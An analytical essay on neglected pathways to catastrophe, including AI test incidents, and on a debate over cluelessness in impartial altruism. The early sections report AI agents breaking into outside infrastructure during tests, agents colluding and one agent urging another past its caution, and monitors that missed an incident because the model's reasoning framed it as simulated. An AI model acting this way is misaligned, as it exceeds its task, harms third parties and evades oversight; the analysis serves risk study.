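Anthropic's incidents are a small example of a shared cause. They involved four different models, but the same outside company had built all four tests. Repeating an exercise with several models would therefore not have provided independent checks of its safety.

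A safeguard can depend on the system it is supposed to check. When Anthropic later tried out new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the exercise as simulated. Another monitor that read the same text might have made the same mistake, so a monitor that looked only at where data was being sent would be a more valuable second barrier, because it would fail for different reasons.

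The least explored step is how a widespread failure becomes a lasting one. Engineers have detailed records of outages that ended within days, but far less evidence about a fault that affects power, transport and medicine together for longer than their stocks last. A government could begin with a census of which models and computing companies essential services and their suppliers use, and whether their backups depend on the same ones. To avoid helping attackers, a regulator could keep the details confidential and publish only how concentrated each sector's dependence is.

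### Interactions among many AI agents

Tests usually examine one AI model at a time, but groups can behave in ways that these tests don't reveal. At OpenAI, agents divided the work and sometimes helped with projects that could make them fail their own tasks. According to METR, this allowed the group to do things that no member could have done alone. A few agents refused to take part, and some objected to particular actions.

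Agents also influenced each other's judgment. OpenAI describes one agent that noted in its reasoning that it should not harm outside systems. It paused, but continued after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead and giving it six minutes. A test of the first agent alone might have recorded only its caution.

Testing every combination is impossible. A group of 1,200 agents contains 719,400 pairs, and most of the interesting behaviour may need three or more agents. Researchers therefore need to know which features of a group matter, such as whether its members share a memory, can give each other instructions or benefit from each other's success. In 2025 a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this area, classified failures among AI systems as miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The start of this pathway was therefore not new, but the July incident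 provided a detailed case of something close to collusion.

It is less clear what would happen among agents that belong to different owners and do ordinary work. Many of the July agents had impossible tasks and a great deal of computing time, which put them under unusual pressure. OpenAI found that the tendency to break into infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that come with its public chatbot. This is encouraging, but if the rate were 100 times lower, 100 times as many agents in similar situations would still cause as many incidents.

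A useful experiment would put agents from several companies, with their usual safeguards on, in a properly isolated copy of a market or supply network. Researchers would vary the number of agents and how they communicate, and give some of them impossible tasks. They would measure whether harm grows in proportion to the number of agents or increases suddenly past some number. A sudden increase would be more worrying because small trials would give no warning of it.

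### Interactions between separate hazards

Disasters can also interact. A 2024 paper on the "global polycrisis", by Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues, describes three ways crises in different global systems can become connected. Several systems may be under the same stress, one crisis may set off another, or crises may feed back on each other. A drought, for instance, could raise food prices in many countries at once. Riots in one of them could close a port and raise prices elsewhere, which could lead to more riots.

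This classification helps to describe a pathway but not to estimate how likely it is. Ten hazards can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. The order matters too, since a pandemic that breaks out during a war is different from one that was already spreading when the war began. Most combinations probably do no more harm than the same hazards would separately, so studying them all would waste much effort.

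One way to choose which pathways to study is to look at recovery times. Slow recovery makes two disasters more likely to overlap, even when neither causes the other. Suppose they are independent, and the second has a 2% chance of starting in any year. If the world needs five years to recover from the first, the chance that the second begins during that time is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If recovery takes 20 years, the chance is about 33%.

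It remains unclear how much worse the first disaster would make the second. Researchers could take a few pairs of disasters with long recovery times and estimate the deaths from each disaster alone, from both at once, and from one following the other, in each order. They would learn most from pairs in which responding to either disaster requires the same resources, such as ships, fertiliser or repair crews. If the combined toll were close to the sum of the separate tolls, they could move on to another pair.

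### Failed recovery

Societies have recovered from terrible losses many times. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, yet European societies continued and the population eventually grew back. This is evidence against the idea that mass death easily leads to permanent collapse. But most of the survivors were farmers who could feed themselves, which few people in a modern city could do. We also know far more about disease and agriculture than medieval Europeans did, however.

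Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can recover without bringing back today's institutions or technology, as long as they keep, or can restore, the capacity for a viable future. Survivors who could no longer make computer chips, for example, might still recover in this sense.

Recovery also depends on things a catastrophe may already have damaged. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that the same institutions may be needed both to prevent a catastrophe and to recover from it. For example, a health ministry that failed to stop a pandemic might have been the only body able to organise vaccination afterwards. An estimate that treats prevention and recovery as independent would then be too optimistic.

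Comparing how long the stock of each essential supply lasts with how long production takes to restart can identify some of the weak points. A city with 14 days of water-treatment chemicals can keep its water safe if the factory restarts in 10 days, but it needs another source for six days if the restart takes 20. The problem is more serious when the factory's workers need the city's water, because the shortage then delays the repair that would end it.

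The July incident included a minor example of incomplete recovery. OpenAI repaired the affected service, and agents began to misuse it again the day after testing resumed. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access. Each repair restored the service before people fully understood what had gone wrong.

Grid operators already plan and practise "black starts", in which they restart power stations without outside electricity. Governments could extend these exercises by assuming that telephones, computing services and fuel deliveries have also failed. Such drills would test recovery over days or weeks. For longer periods, researchers could ask which skills, tools and materials a surviving region would need to make replacements for its worn-out equipment.

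### Harm caused by protective measures

Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the possibility that people who study existential risk recommend measures that do more harm than good. They think this risk is currently high because the field relies on a narrow set of moral assumptions and on simple models that treat threats separately. In their view, the belief that an enormous future is at stake can also make exceptional actions seem justified. They want researchers to state their assumptions openly, use a wider range of methods and let the public help judge the results.

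Their warning describes a plausible first step, but it doesn't show how often such recommendations would be adopted or what effects they would have. People with unusual moral views can recommend sensible measures, such as better ventilation in hospitals, and popular, democratically chosen measures can backfire. Public involvement might prevent some mistakes, especially those that harm people the experts have overlooked, but it can't replace tracing a measure's effects.

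The incidents themselves are the clearest recent example. OpenAI and Anthropic were running these tests partly to decide which safeguards their models needed before release. They had left off some existing safeguards to get accurate results, so tests meant to protect the public led to attacks on outside organisations.

Companies should improve the isolation of their tests before they consider giving them up. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a serious breach, and the tests reduce the chance of an equally serious disaster after release from 20% to 10%. The chance of at least one breach is about 9.5%, so the tests do almost as much harm as good. If better isolation lowers the risk per test to one in a million, the chance of a breach falls to about 0.1% and nearly all of the benefit remains.

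Responses to an incident can also have side effects. eSecurity Planet reports that Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models while it strengthened its defences. This prevented further accidents of that kind, but anyone who released a model during such a pause would know less about it. METR worried that its own investigation might discourage AI companies from inviting independent researchers in future. It acknowledged that this concern had affected some of its wording and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions.

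Automatic shutdown could create another pathway. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, and it eventually wants shutdowns that need no human decision. This seems wise for research, but if a company used the same rule for a model that hundreds of hospitals relied on, a false alarm could cut them all off at once. The hospitals would need a safe alternative, and somebody would have to check that it didn't depend on the same model.

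The designers of a measure could find out whether it does more good than harm by writing down, before adopting it, how it might make things worse and choosing a statistic that would show this. For example, a hospital regulator could introduce certificates for AI systems in some regions first, then compare how many trained staff hospitals keep in regions with and without them. This would test the effect on staffing, but not whether the loss of staff could become permanent.

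Recovery is probably the most valuable link to study, because it is poorly understood in all five kinds of pathway, including gradual disempowerment.

| Kind of pathway | What is known | Missing link | Study that would fill it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operating failures | Faulty tests, open connections and missed warnings let AI agents break into outside organisations | From a breach to the lasting loss of an essential service | Drills in hospitals and power grids that assume a breach went unnoticed for days |
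| Shared dependence | One bad update can disrupt many sectors, which have so far recovered | A failure that affects several sectors for longer than their stocks last | A census of suppliers, their suppliers and the backups |
| Interactions among AI agents or between hazards | Agents can pool their work and override each other's caution; crises can spread between systems | Whether harm grows suddenly with more agents, and how much worse one disaster makes the next | Isolated trials with agents from several companies; estimates for pairs of disasters that need the same resources |
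| Failed recovery | Societies have survived very large losses of life | Why modern survivors and their descendants would never rebuild | Restart drills without power, telephones or fuel; studies of what a region needs to replace its own equipment |
| Harm from protective measures | Safety tests have caused real breaches | Whether a measure's side effects outweigh its benefits | Gradual introduction, with a measure of possible harm chosen in advance |

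## Choosing what to do when some pathways are unknown

A regulator that first introduces AI certificates in a few regions can watch for a side effect it has thought of, such as hospitals dismissing trained staff, but it can't choose a statistic to track one that nobody has thought of. It still has to decide whether to issue the certificates, and not issuing them would also have unforeseen consequences. DiGiovanni, who raised the problem of missing prosaic pathways in his exchange with Wei Dai, argues that people who want to do the most good for the whole world can't avoid this difficulty. In August 2026, dozens of writers tried to refute his argument.

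### Uncertainty, unawareness and complex cluelessness

Someone about to roll a die doesn't know the result but can list all six possibilities and decide what each is worth. Trade-offs are still possible under this ordinary uncertainty. Suppose plan B would save two more lives than plan A in one possible future, while A would save one more life than B in another future that is three times as likely. Plan A is better in expectation, by three to two.

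People who are unaware of some pathways lack the inputs for this calculation. Some pathways have never occurred to anyone. Others have been considered only as part of a broad category such as "AI takes over", which covers such different futures that nobody can say how valuable they are overall. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill doubt that this is a new kind of problem, since people under ordinary uncertainty also lack information and still weigh the possibilities. DiGiovanni replies that people under ordinary uncertainty can at least specify the possibilities they are weighing.

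Greaves had earlier described a related predicament, complex cluelessness. A person is in it when there are reasons to think that one action's unforeseeable consequences would tend to be much better than another's, and reasons to think the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Training more AI safety researchers might be an example. The researchers would find more faults in AI systems, but companies might also hire them and release those systems sooner.

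DiGiovanni considers unawareness a major source of complex cluelessness, but not the same thing. Someone aware of every possible outcome could still be clueless if the evidence about those outcomes conflicted badly enough. Being unaware of many outcomes also wouldn't make someone clueless if the missing ones were too minor to matter.

### The argument and its three premises

The argument is about impartial altruism, which gives weight to everyone's welfare, however distant in space or time. It has three premises:

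- **Normative:** to prefer action A to action B on impartial grounds, a person needs reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, who could add up all the consequences, would find A better. It isn't enough that A seems sensible.
- **Conceptual:** if a person's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, they have no grounds for expecting that idealised verdict to favour A, to favour B or to be a tie.
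- **Empirical:** our understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring one action to another on impartial grounds. DiGiovanni accepts that there are impartial reasons for and against most actions, but he thinks nobody can tell which reasons outweigh the others. He also thinks other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people.

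Most of his evidence concerns the third premise. The largest consequences of present actions may depend on superintelligent AI or on civilisations spread through space, and nobody has seen how either works. He doesn't think looking only ten years ahead avoids the problem. If AI brought about a century of change in that decade, predicting the outcome would be about as hard as predicting the year 2000 was in 1900.

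He also points to past reversals of judgement. Greaves and MacAskill imagined medieval people who wanted to improve the distant future. These people probably would not have thought of the value of science, and might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence. More recently, warnings that advanced AI could be catastrophic may have helped inspire the founding of the companies now building it. Altruists have also kept finding larger groups to care about. Someone who sets out to reduce poverty may learn that farmed animals outnumber people, then that wild animals outnumber farmed ones, and then that future beings could outnumber them all.

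This record is suggestive but selective, because people remember the arguments that changed their plans better than the many that didn't. A fairer test would list every new consideration a field examined and calculate the share that reversed a decision. If that share were 5%, the chance that at least one of the next ten considerations would reverse a decision would be about 40%. If it were 30%, the chance would be about 97%.

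### Expected value as a range

DiGiovanni doesn't give up on expected value, but he calculates it as a range:

1. List the broad possibilities one has thought of, and add a catch-all for the rest.
2. Break each of them into finer versions.
3. Give each finer version a value. Since the evidence doesn't determine how likely the versions are, use every set of probabilities that is consistent with it.
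4. Calculate the expected value of each action under every set.
5. Prefer one action to another only if it has the higher expected value under all of them.

Philosophers call the last step the maximality rule. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* had already argued that many priorities effective altruists propose seem in tension with it.

In the earlier example of government safety inspections for AI, suppose that inspections are worth +10 compared with having none if they make companies more careful, and −5 if they make companies complacent. Suppose also that nothing else matters, and that the evidence is consistent with any probability of greater care from 20% to 80%.

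| Probabilities | Companies more careful | Companies complacent | Expected difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 80% | 20% | +7 |
| Even | 50% | 50% | +2.5 |
| Gloomy | 20% | 80% | −2 |

The difference runs from −2 to +7. Because this range includes zero, the government has no justified preference between inspecting and not inspecting. This does not mean the two options are equally good. If they were, any small bonus would make one of them better. But a bonus worth 1 would only shift the range to between −1 and +8, which still includes zero.

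The calculation also shows what evidence would help. Inspections break even when the probability of greater care is one in three, so a study that ruled out lower probabilities would settle the question. In practice, the catch-all includes effects that no such study covers, and these would widen the range.

Two actions can be comparable even when their ranges overlap. A shelter might be worth anywhere from 0 to 9, and the same shelter with a spare water pump anywhere from 1 to 10. If the pump adds 1 under every set of probabilities, the shelter with the pump is better.

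DiGiovanni rejects averaging the rows of the table and acting on +2.5, because the average needs weights for the rows, and there is no more basis for those than for the original probabilities. He concedes that the ends of the range are somewhat arbitrary too, but thinks a vague range misrepresents people's knowledge less than an exact number does. The drawback is that a person who allows enough sets of probabilities can make almost any two actions incomparable.

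### Why everyday choices escape

Nobody can list everything that might follow from eating a sandwich. DiGiovanni thinks people can still be confident that it won't kill them, because they understand roughly how food and digestion work and have a long record of eating lunch safely. For someone who only wants a good lunch, the range of expected values is therefore narrow and stays on one side of zero. If the goal were the welfare of everyone who will ever live, the effects of the same sandwich would be as hard to know as those of any other action.

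He treats this as a matter of degree. A comparison fails once it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear when understanding becomes too coarse to support a best guess. It also rejects the most radical reading of his conclusion, that people are clueless in every situation.

Much work on existential risk involves choices that are harder than picking a sandwich but easier than trying to improve the whole future. A hospital manager who wants to keep the wards running can easily decide to store two weeks of fuel, because the manager knows how generators work and has records of past power cuts. Lowering the probability of human extinction this century is harder, but still easier than the problem facing DiGiovanni's altruist, who must also consider what surviving humans would do to everyone else. DiGiovanni's argument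 is therefore weaker against people who only want to prevent extinction, and weakest where they have closely studied the links in a pathway.

### The competition

The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) ran from 17 to 23 August and invited critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. In *Results*, Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report that the essay competition drew 76 entries. Elliott Thornley won the first prize of $2,500, and two other writers won $1,500 each. The judges did not award an additional prize of up to $50,000 for an outstanding entry because none of the essays had significantly changed their minds.

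The judges were Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni himself. Clifton had contributed key points to the argument, and Mogensen had published a similar one, so none of them was neutral. Their remaining unconvinced is therefore only weak evidence that the argument is sound. Their specific objections are more useful because readers can check them.

### Thornley on third and mixed actions

Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, accepted ranges of expected value but tried to show that some preferences still hold. He used mixed actions, in which a person chooses between options at random.

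Suppose a health agency has time to make only one drug before an outbreak. An antiviral would save 100 people if the cause is a virus, and an antibiotic would save 100 if it is a bacterium. A weak general-purpose drug would save 40 either way. The evidence is consistent with any probability of a virus from 10% to 90%. Neither specialised drug beats the weak one across this whole range, since either might save only 10 people in expectation. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the specialised drugs would save 50 in expectation whatever the probability of a virus, which is always better than the weak drug's 40.

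The weak drug is nowhere-optimal, Thornley's term for an option that isn't the best under any set of probabilities. But a general-purpose drug that saved 60 people would be the single best choice when the probability of a virus is between 40% and 60%. Thornley's rule is to reject actions that one can identify as nowhere-optimal and to choose one that is the single best under at least one set of probabilities. If this rule is right, some impartial preferences are justified after all.

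Clifton called the argument neat but had doubts. Once the coin had landed on the antibiotic, the agency would no longer have reason to prefer it to the weak drug, so it seems odd to require the agency to prefer the toss. He also thought that an option gains very little support from being best under one set of probabilities. In his example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice under one set and terrible under another, where the best choice is to leave and campaign for a pause.

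Thornley also had trouble making the rule practical. He had proposed comparing an action with slight variants of itself. For example, someone who donates $5.00 can hardly expect to find that amount better than both $4.99 and $5.01. A commenter pointed out that this doesn't make $5.00 worse than either. Thornley agreed that the test fails. He instead asked whether ideal reflection could ever show an action to be at least tied for best among all available actions, which he admitted is much harder to answer.

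He had expected extreme actions, such as giving all one's money to charity, to be the easiest to identify as best under some set of probabilities. This is awkward for decisions about existential risk, where an extreme measure can do great damage if the probabilities used to justify it are wrong.

### Vinding on degrees of justification

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, argued against the maximality rule itself in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026). He had dealt with all three judges before and entered under a pseudonym because he thought blind review was fairer.

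In one of his cases, a group of beings faces torture for life. Someone can do nothing, or take an action whose expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Under the maximality rule there is no justified preference for acting. If slightly different evidence removed the nanosecond, acting would suddenly become fully justified. Vinding thinks that justification should instead come in degrees. For an action whose range crosses zero when compared with doing nothing, he suggests

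degree = (low end + high end) / (high end − low end),

which runs from −1 to 1. The inspections, with a range from −2 to +7, would score 5/9, or about 0.56. That is well short of full justification but is still a reason to go ahead.

Vinding offered the formula only as an illustration, and the judges found faults in it. Mogensen thought that whether one should prefer A to B seems to be a yes-or-no question, and wanted a clearer account of what it would mean for the answer to come in degrees. Vinding suggested favouring the action whose range has the higher midpoint when neither action is better under every set of probabilities. Clifton objected that an event neither action affects can change which action this rule favours. Vinding himself gave an example of this, shown in the table, where A and B are actions, Z is an event that will happen either way, and each row is a different set of probabilities.

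| | A | B | Z | A and Z | B and Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Set 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Set 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set 4 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Range | −1 to 1 | −2 to 0 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 0 | −1 to 1 |

The middle of A's range is higher than the middle of B's without Z, but lower once Z is included, even though Z adds the same amount to both actions in every row. Vinding replied that this may be acceptable, because the comparison is between expected total outcomes, and Z changes the range of those totals differently for A and B. It would still be strange for a government to drop its AI inspections because of an earthquake that the inspections could neither cause nor prevent. Clifton said he would lean towards using the midpoint of the differences between A and B instead, which Z doesn't change, although that rule can rank A above B, B above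 a third action C, and C above A.

DiGiovanni objected that, once he allows for everything he is unaware of, he can't tell whether the high end of a range is further from zero than the low end. The formula depends on that comparison, so the inspections' score would fall from 0.56 to −0.18 if their low end were −10 instead of −2. Vinding's criticism of the maximality rule is more convincing than his replacement for it, because the replacement relies on the two most extreme estimates, which are usually the ones people know least about.

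### Bottom-up bracketing

A writer using the name Impartial Partially won the other second prize for defending bottom-up bracketing. Bracketing means basing a decision on the consequences one is not clueless about and setting the others aside. In the bottom-up version, as Aldred and Tremlett describe it on their results page, one asks which action is better for each affected person separately and counts only the people for whom there is an answer.

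Suppose a charity can treat a sick child. The treatment is clearly better for the child, but nobody can say whether it is better or worse for any particular stranger in the distant future. The charity should therefore treat the child. Top-down bracketing starts from groups of people and acts on the answer for the largest group that has a clear one, even if this goes against the only individual with a clear complaint. The winning essay argues that altruistic reasons come from individuals, so there is no good ground for overriding that person's complaint.

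Mogensen thought the result might depend on how one identifies people. Suppose option B would leave exactly one person very badly or very well off, but nobody knows who. Then no named individual clearly gains or loses. But if one calls whoever that person would be "Twiggy", it may be clear whether Twiggy gains or loses. DiGiovanni said the essay had moved him towards the bottom-up version, but he doubted that the best forms of bracketing would guide action. For instance, giving to a malaria charity seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and he doesn't know how to weigh the benefits against the harms.

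For existential risk, bracketing would shift attention to people alive now, who would die in an extinction this century. Protecting them might still justify much work on pandemics or AI. But if nobody can tell whether AI inspections make a particular living person safer, bracketing would set that person aside as well.

### Ignoring unawareness or trusting a best guess

In *A case for ignoring unawareness*, Crisford (2026) points out that impartial altruists face imprecision even without unawareness. They have to choose a prior (the probabilities they start from before seeing the evidence) and decide how different goods and harms compare, such as how much happiness would make up for an hour of severe pain. Crisford considers these choices more troubling than unawareness in one respect, because they may have no objectively correct answer even for someone who knows every relevant fact.

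This argument works best against people who accept somewhat arbitrary priors and values but refuse to make arbitrary guesses about unknown pathways. They could restore consistency by accepting the guesses too, or equally by concluding that they were more clueless than they had thought. Showing that ignoring unawareness is the right response therefore takes a further argument.

Michael Dickens, another shortlisted writer, defended best guesses by pointing to forecasting. Skilled forecasters do better than chance on geopolitical questions even though each year brings unfamiliar events, so people already rely on experience that doesn't exactly match the new case. DiGiovanni agrees that this is some evidence for trusting intuition, but thinks it applies too narrowly, because surprises in geopolitics are mostly variations on known mechanisms and forecasters soon learn whether they were right.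 His objection is fair for predictions about the distant future, but less so for predictions about, say, how hospitals will respond to AI certificates next year.

### Measures that people call robust

A common response is to look for "robust" measures, which would be good whatever turns up. Such measures tend to be broad, simple or cautious. DiGiovanni objects that none of these qualities shows that a measure's total effects are better than those of the alternatives. Rules of thumb have worked on familiar problems, where indirect effects were mostly small, but that is little evidence that they will work on problems where indirect effects may make up most of the total.

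He also does not assume that the unknown effects of a cautious measure cancel out. If someone discovers a new way it could backfire, that is evidence about what else might be missing, and the effects can no longer be assumed to balance.

A measure that passes DiGiovanni's test may still not be the one to choose. Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, a food store is worth +1 under both the hopeful and the gloomy probabilities, while the inspections are worth +7 under the hopeful ones and −2 under the gloomy ones. Only the food store is robustly better than doing nothing. But the inspections are better than the food store under the hopeful probabilities and worse under the gloomy ones, so DiGiovanni's rule gives no reason to choose the food store over the inspections. Anyone who chooses it because it is safer is relying on a further principle, such as avoiding the worst case.

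### Stopping AI development

Wei Dai proposed stopping AI development while people looked for what they had missed, and he thought this proposal suffered least from unawareness. One argument for his view is that a world without much more powerful AI would stay closer to the world people already know, where DiGiovanni himself trusts their judgement most. People could also restart development if stopping proved to be a mistake, but if they built a system that took control, they might be unable to undo it.

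But a halt would also prevent other people from doing things that might have turned out very well. DiGiovanni makes this point about interventions in general, and it applies strongly here. Suppose a halt gives people time to prepare, which is worth 3. Continuing would be worth +8 under the hopeful probabilities, perhaps because AI would prevent other catastrophes, and −10 under the gloomy ones. The halt is then worth 3 − 8 = −5 in the hopeful case and 3 + 10 = +13 in the gloomy case, so the range crosses zero.

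A temporary halt may do better. If it only postponed the benefits, and the delay reduced their value by 1 instead of 8, the halt would be worth +2 in the hopeful case. Even if it only postponed the harm in the gloomy case, the time to prepare would be worth 3. The halt would then be better than continuing under both sets of probabilities.

Dai's view is therefore most plausible for a halt that people would be able and willing to lift, and that wouldn't move the work to a less careful country. Even if a proposal avoided every hard question about AI, each of these conditions could fail for ordinary institutional reasons. For example, the agency that enforced the halt might resist its own abolition, or researchers might move into other careers, leaving too few people to use the extra time.

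### General resilience and reversible steps

Unlike measures that block a particular starting event, resilience can help even when nobody foresaw how a disaster would begin. Many pathways pass through the same later steps, such as hunger or the loss of electricity, which food stores and trained repair crews can address. Suppose researchers know 20 pathways, and food runs out in 12 of them. Food stores would help with those 12 and with every unknown pathway that also leads to hunger. The share of unknown pathways that lead to hunger may not also be 60%, since they may be of a different kind, but it is unlikely to be zero.

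But resilience can do harm by changing how people behave before a catastrophe. A government that expected its citizens to survive a nuclear war might take more risks in a crisis, and this would be hard to notice until the crisis came.

Reversible steps can sometimes make a choice clear when the options would otherwise be incomparable. Suppose a policy will do either good worth 10 or harm worth 10, and the probability of good could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. If the policy is permanent, its expected value is between −6 and +6. If officials can notice the harm and cancel the policy after a tenth of the damage has occurred, the range becomes +1.2 to +7.8, so adopting the policy is better than doing nothing at every probability in that range.

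This depends on noticing the harm, which is difficult when nobody has thought of it. If officials missed half of the failures, the average harm would rise from 1 to 5.5, and the range would be −2.4 to +6.9, which crosses zero again. Besides the statistic its designers chose, a trial should therefore include some open-ended monitoring, such as interviews with nurses and repair crews about what has changed. Even then, some effects would remain irreversible. A hospital can cancel its contract for an AI system in a day, but it can't get back the staff it dismissed that quickly.

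### Further research

Vinding recommended studying which strategies are better and building up flexible resources, mainly money and capable people, that others can use once they know more. He argued that past reversals count less against this approach than against specific interventions, because discoveries have overturned particular plans more often than the general policy of learning and saving. Unknown considerations might even strengthen the case for it, since somebody has to find them and be able to act on them.

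In the comments on Vinding's essay, DiGiovanni replied that any concrete version of this strategy would also have large, poorly understood side effects. An organisation that trains capable people, for example, can't control what they work on later. Vinding agreed that the side effects could be large, but thought they only weakened the case for the strategy. The disagreement is again about whether a preference can be partly justified.

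DiGiovanni also describes a case where more research achieves nothing by his standard, even if it has no side effects. The research might lead a person to an action that is robustly better than doing nothing, like the food store. But if the person would otherwise have chosen something like the inspections, which are incomparable with the food store, the research has not clearly improved the outcome. This result depends heavily on the maximality rule, and people who accept degrees of justification can avoid it.

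Research into neglected pathways is easier to defend when it informs a specific decision. In the inspection example, researchers would only need to find out whether the probability of greater care was above one in three, and they could compare the cost of the study with what the government would gain from knowing. A general instruction to think more provides no point at which to stop and can become a reason for never acting.

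If DiGiovanni is right, impartial altruism supports inaction no more than action. People would then have to decide on other grounds, which are strong for many of the measures in question. A hospital, for example, owes its present patients a working generator, whatever the effects on the distant future. Measures that impose serious harm now would lose much more of their justification. A government could no longer defend imprisoning researchers or spying on everyone as a way to protect trillions of future people, because it couldn't show that its policy would help them on balance.
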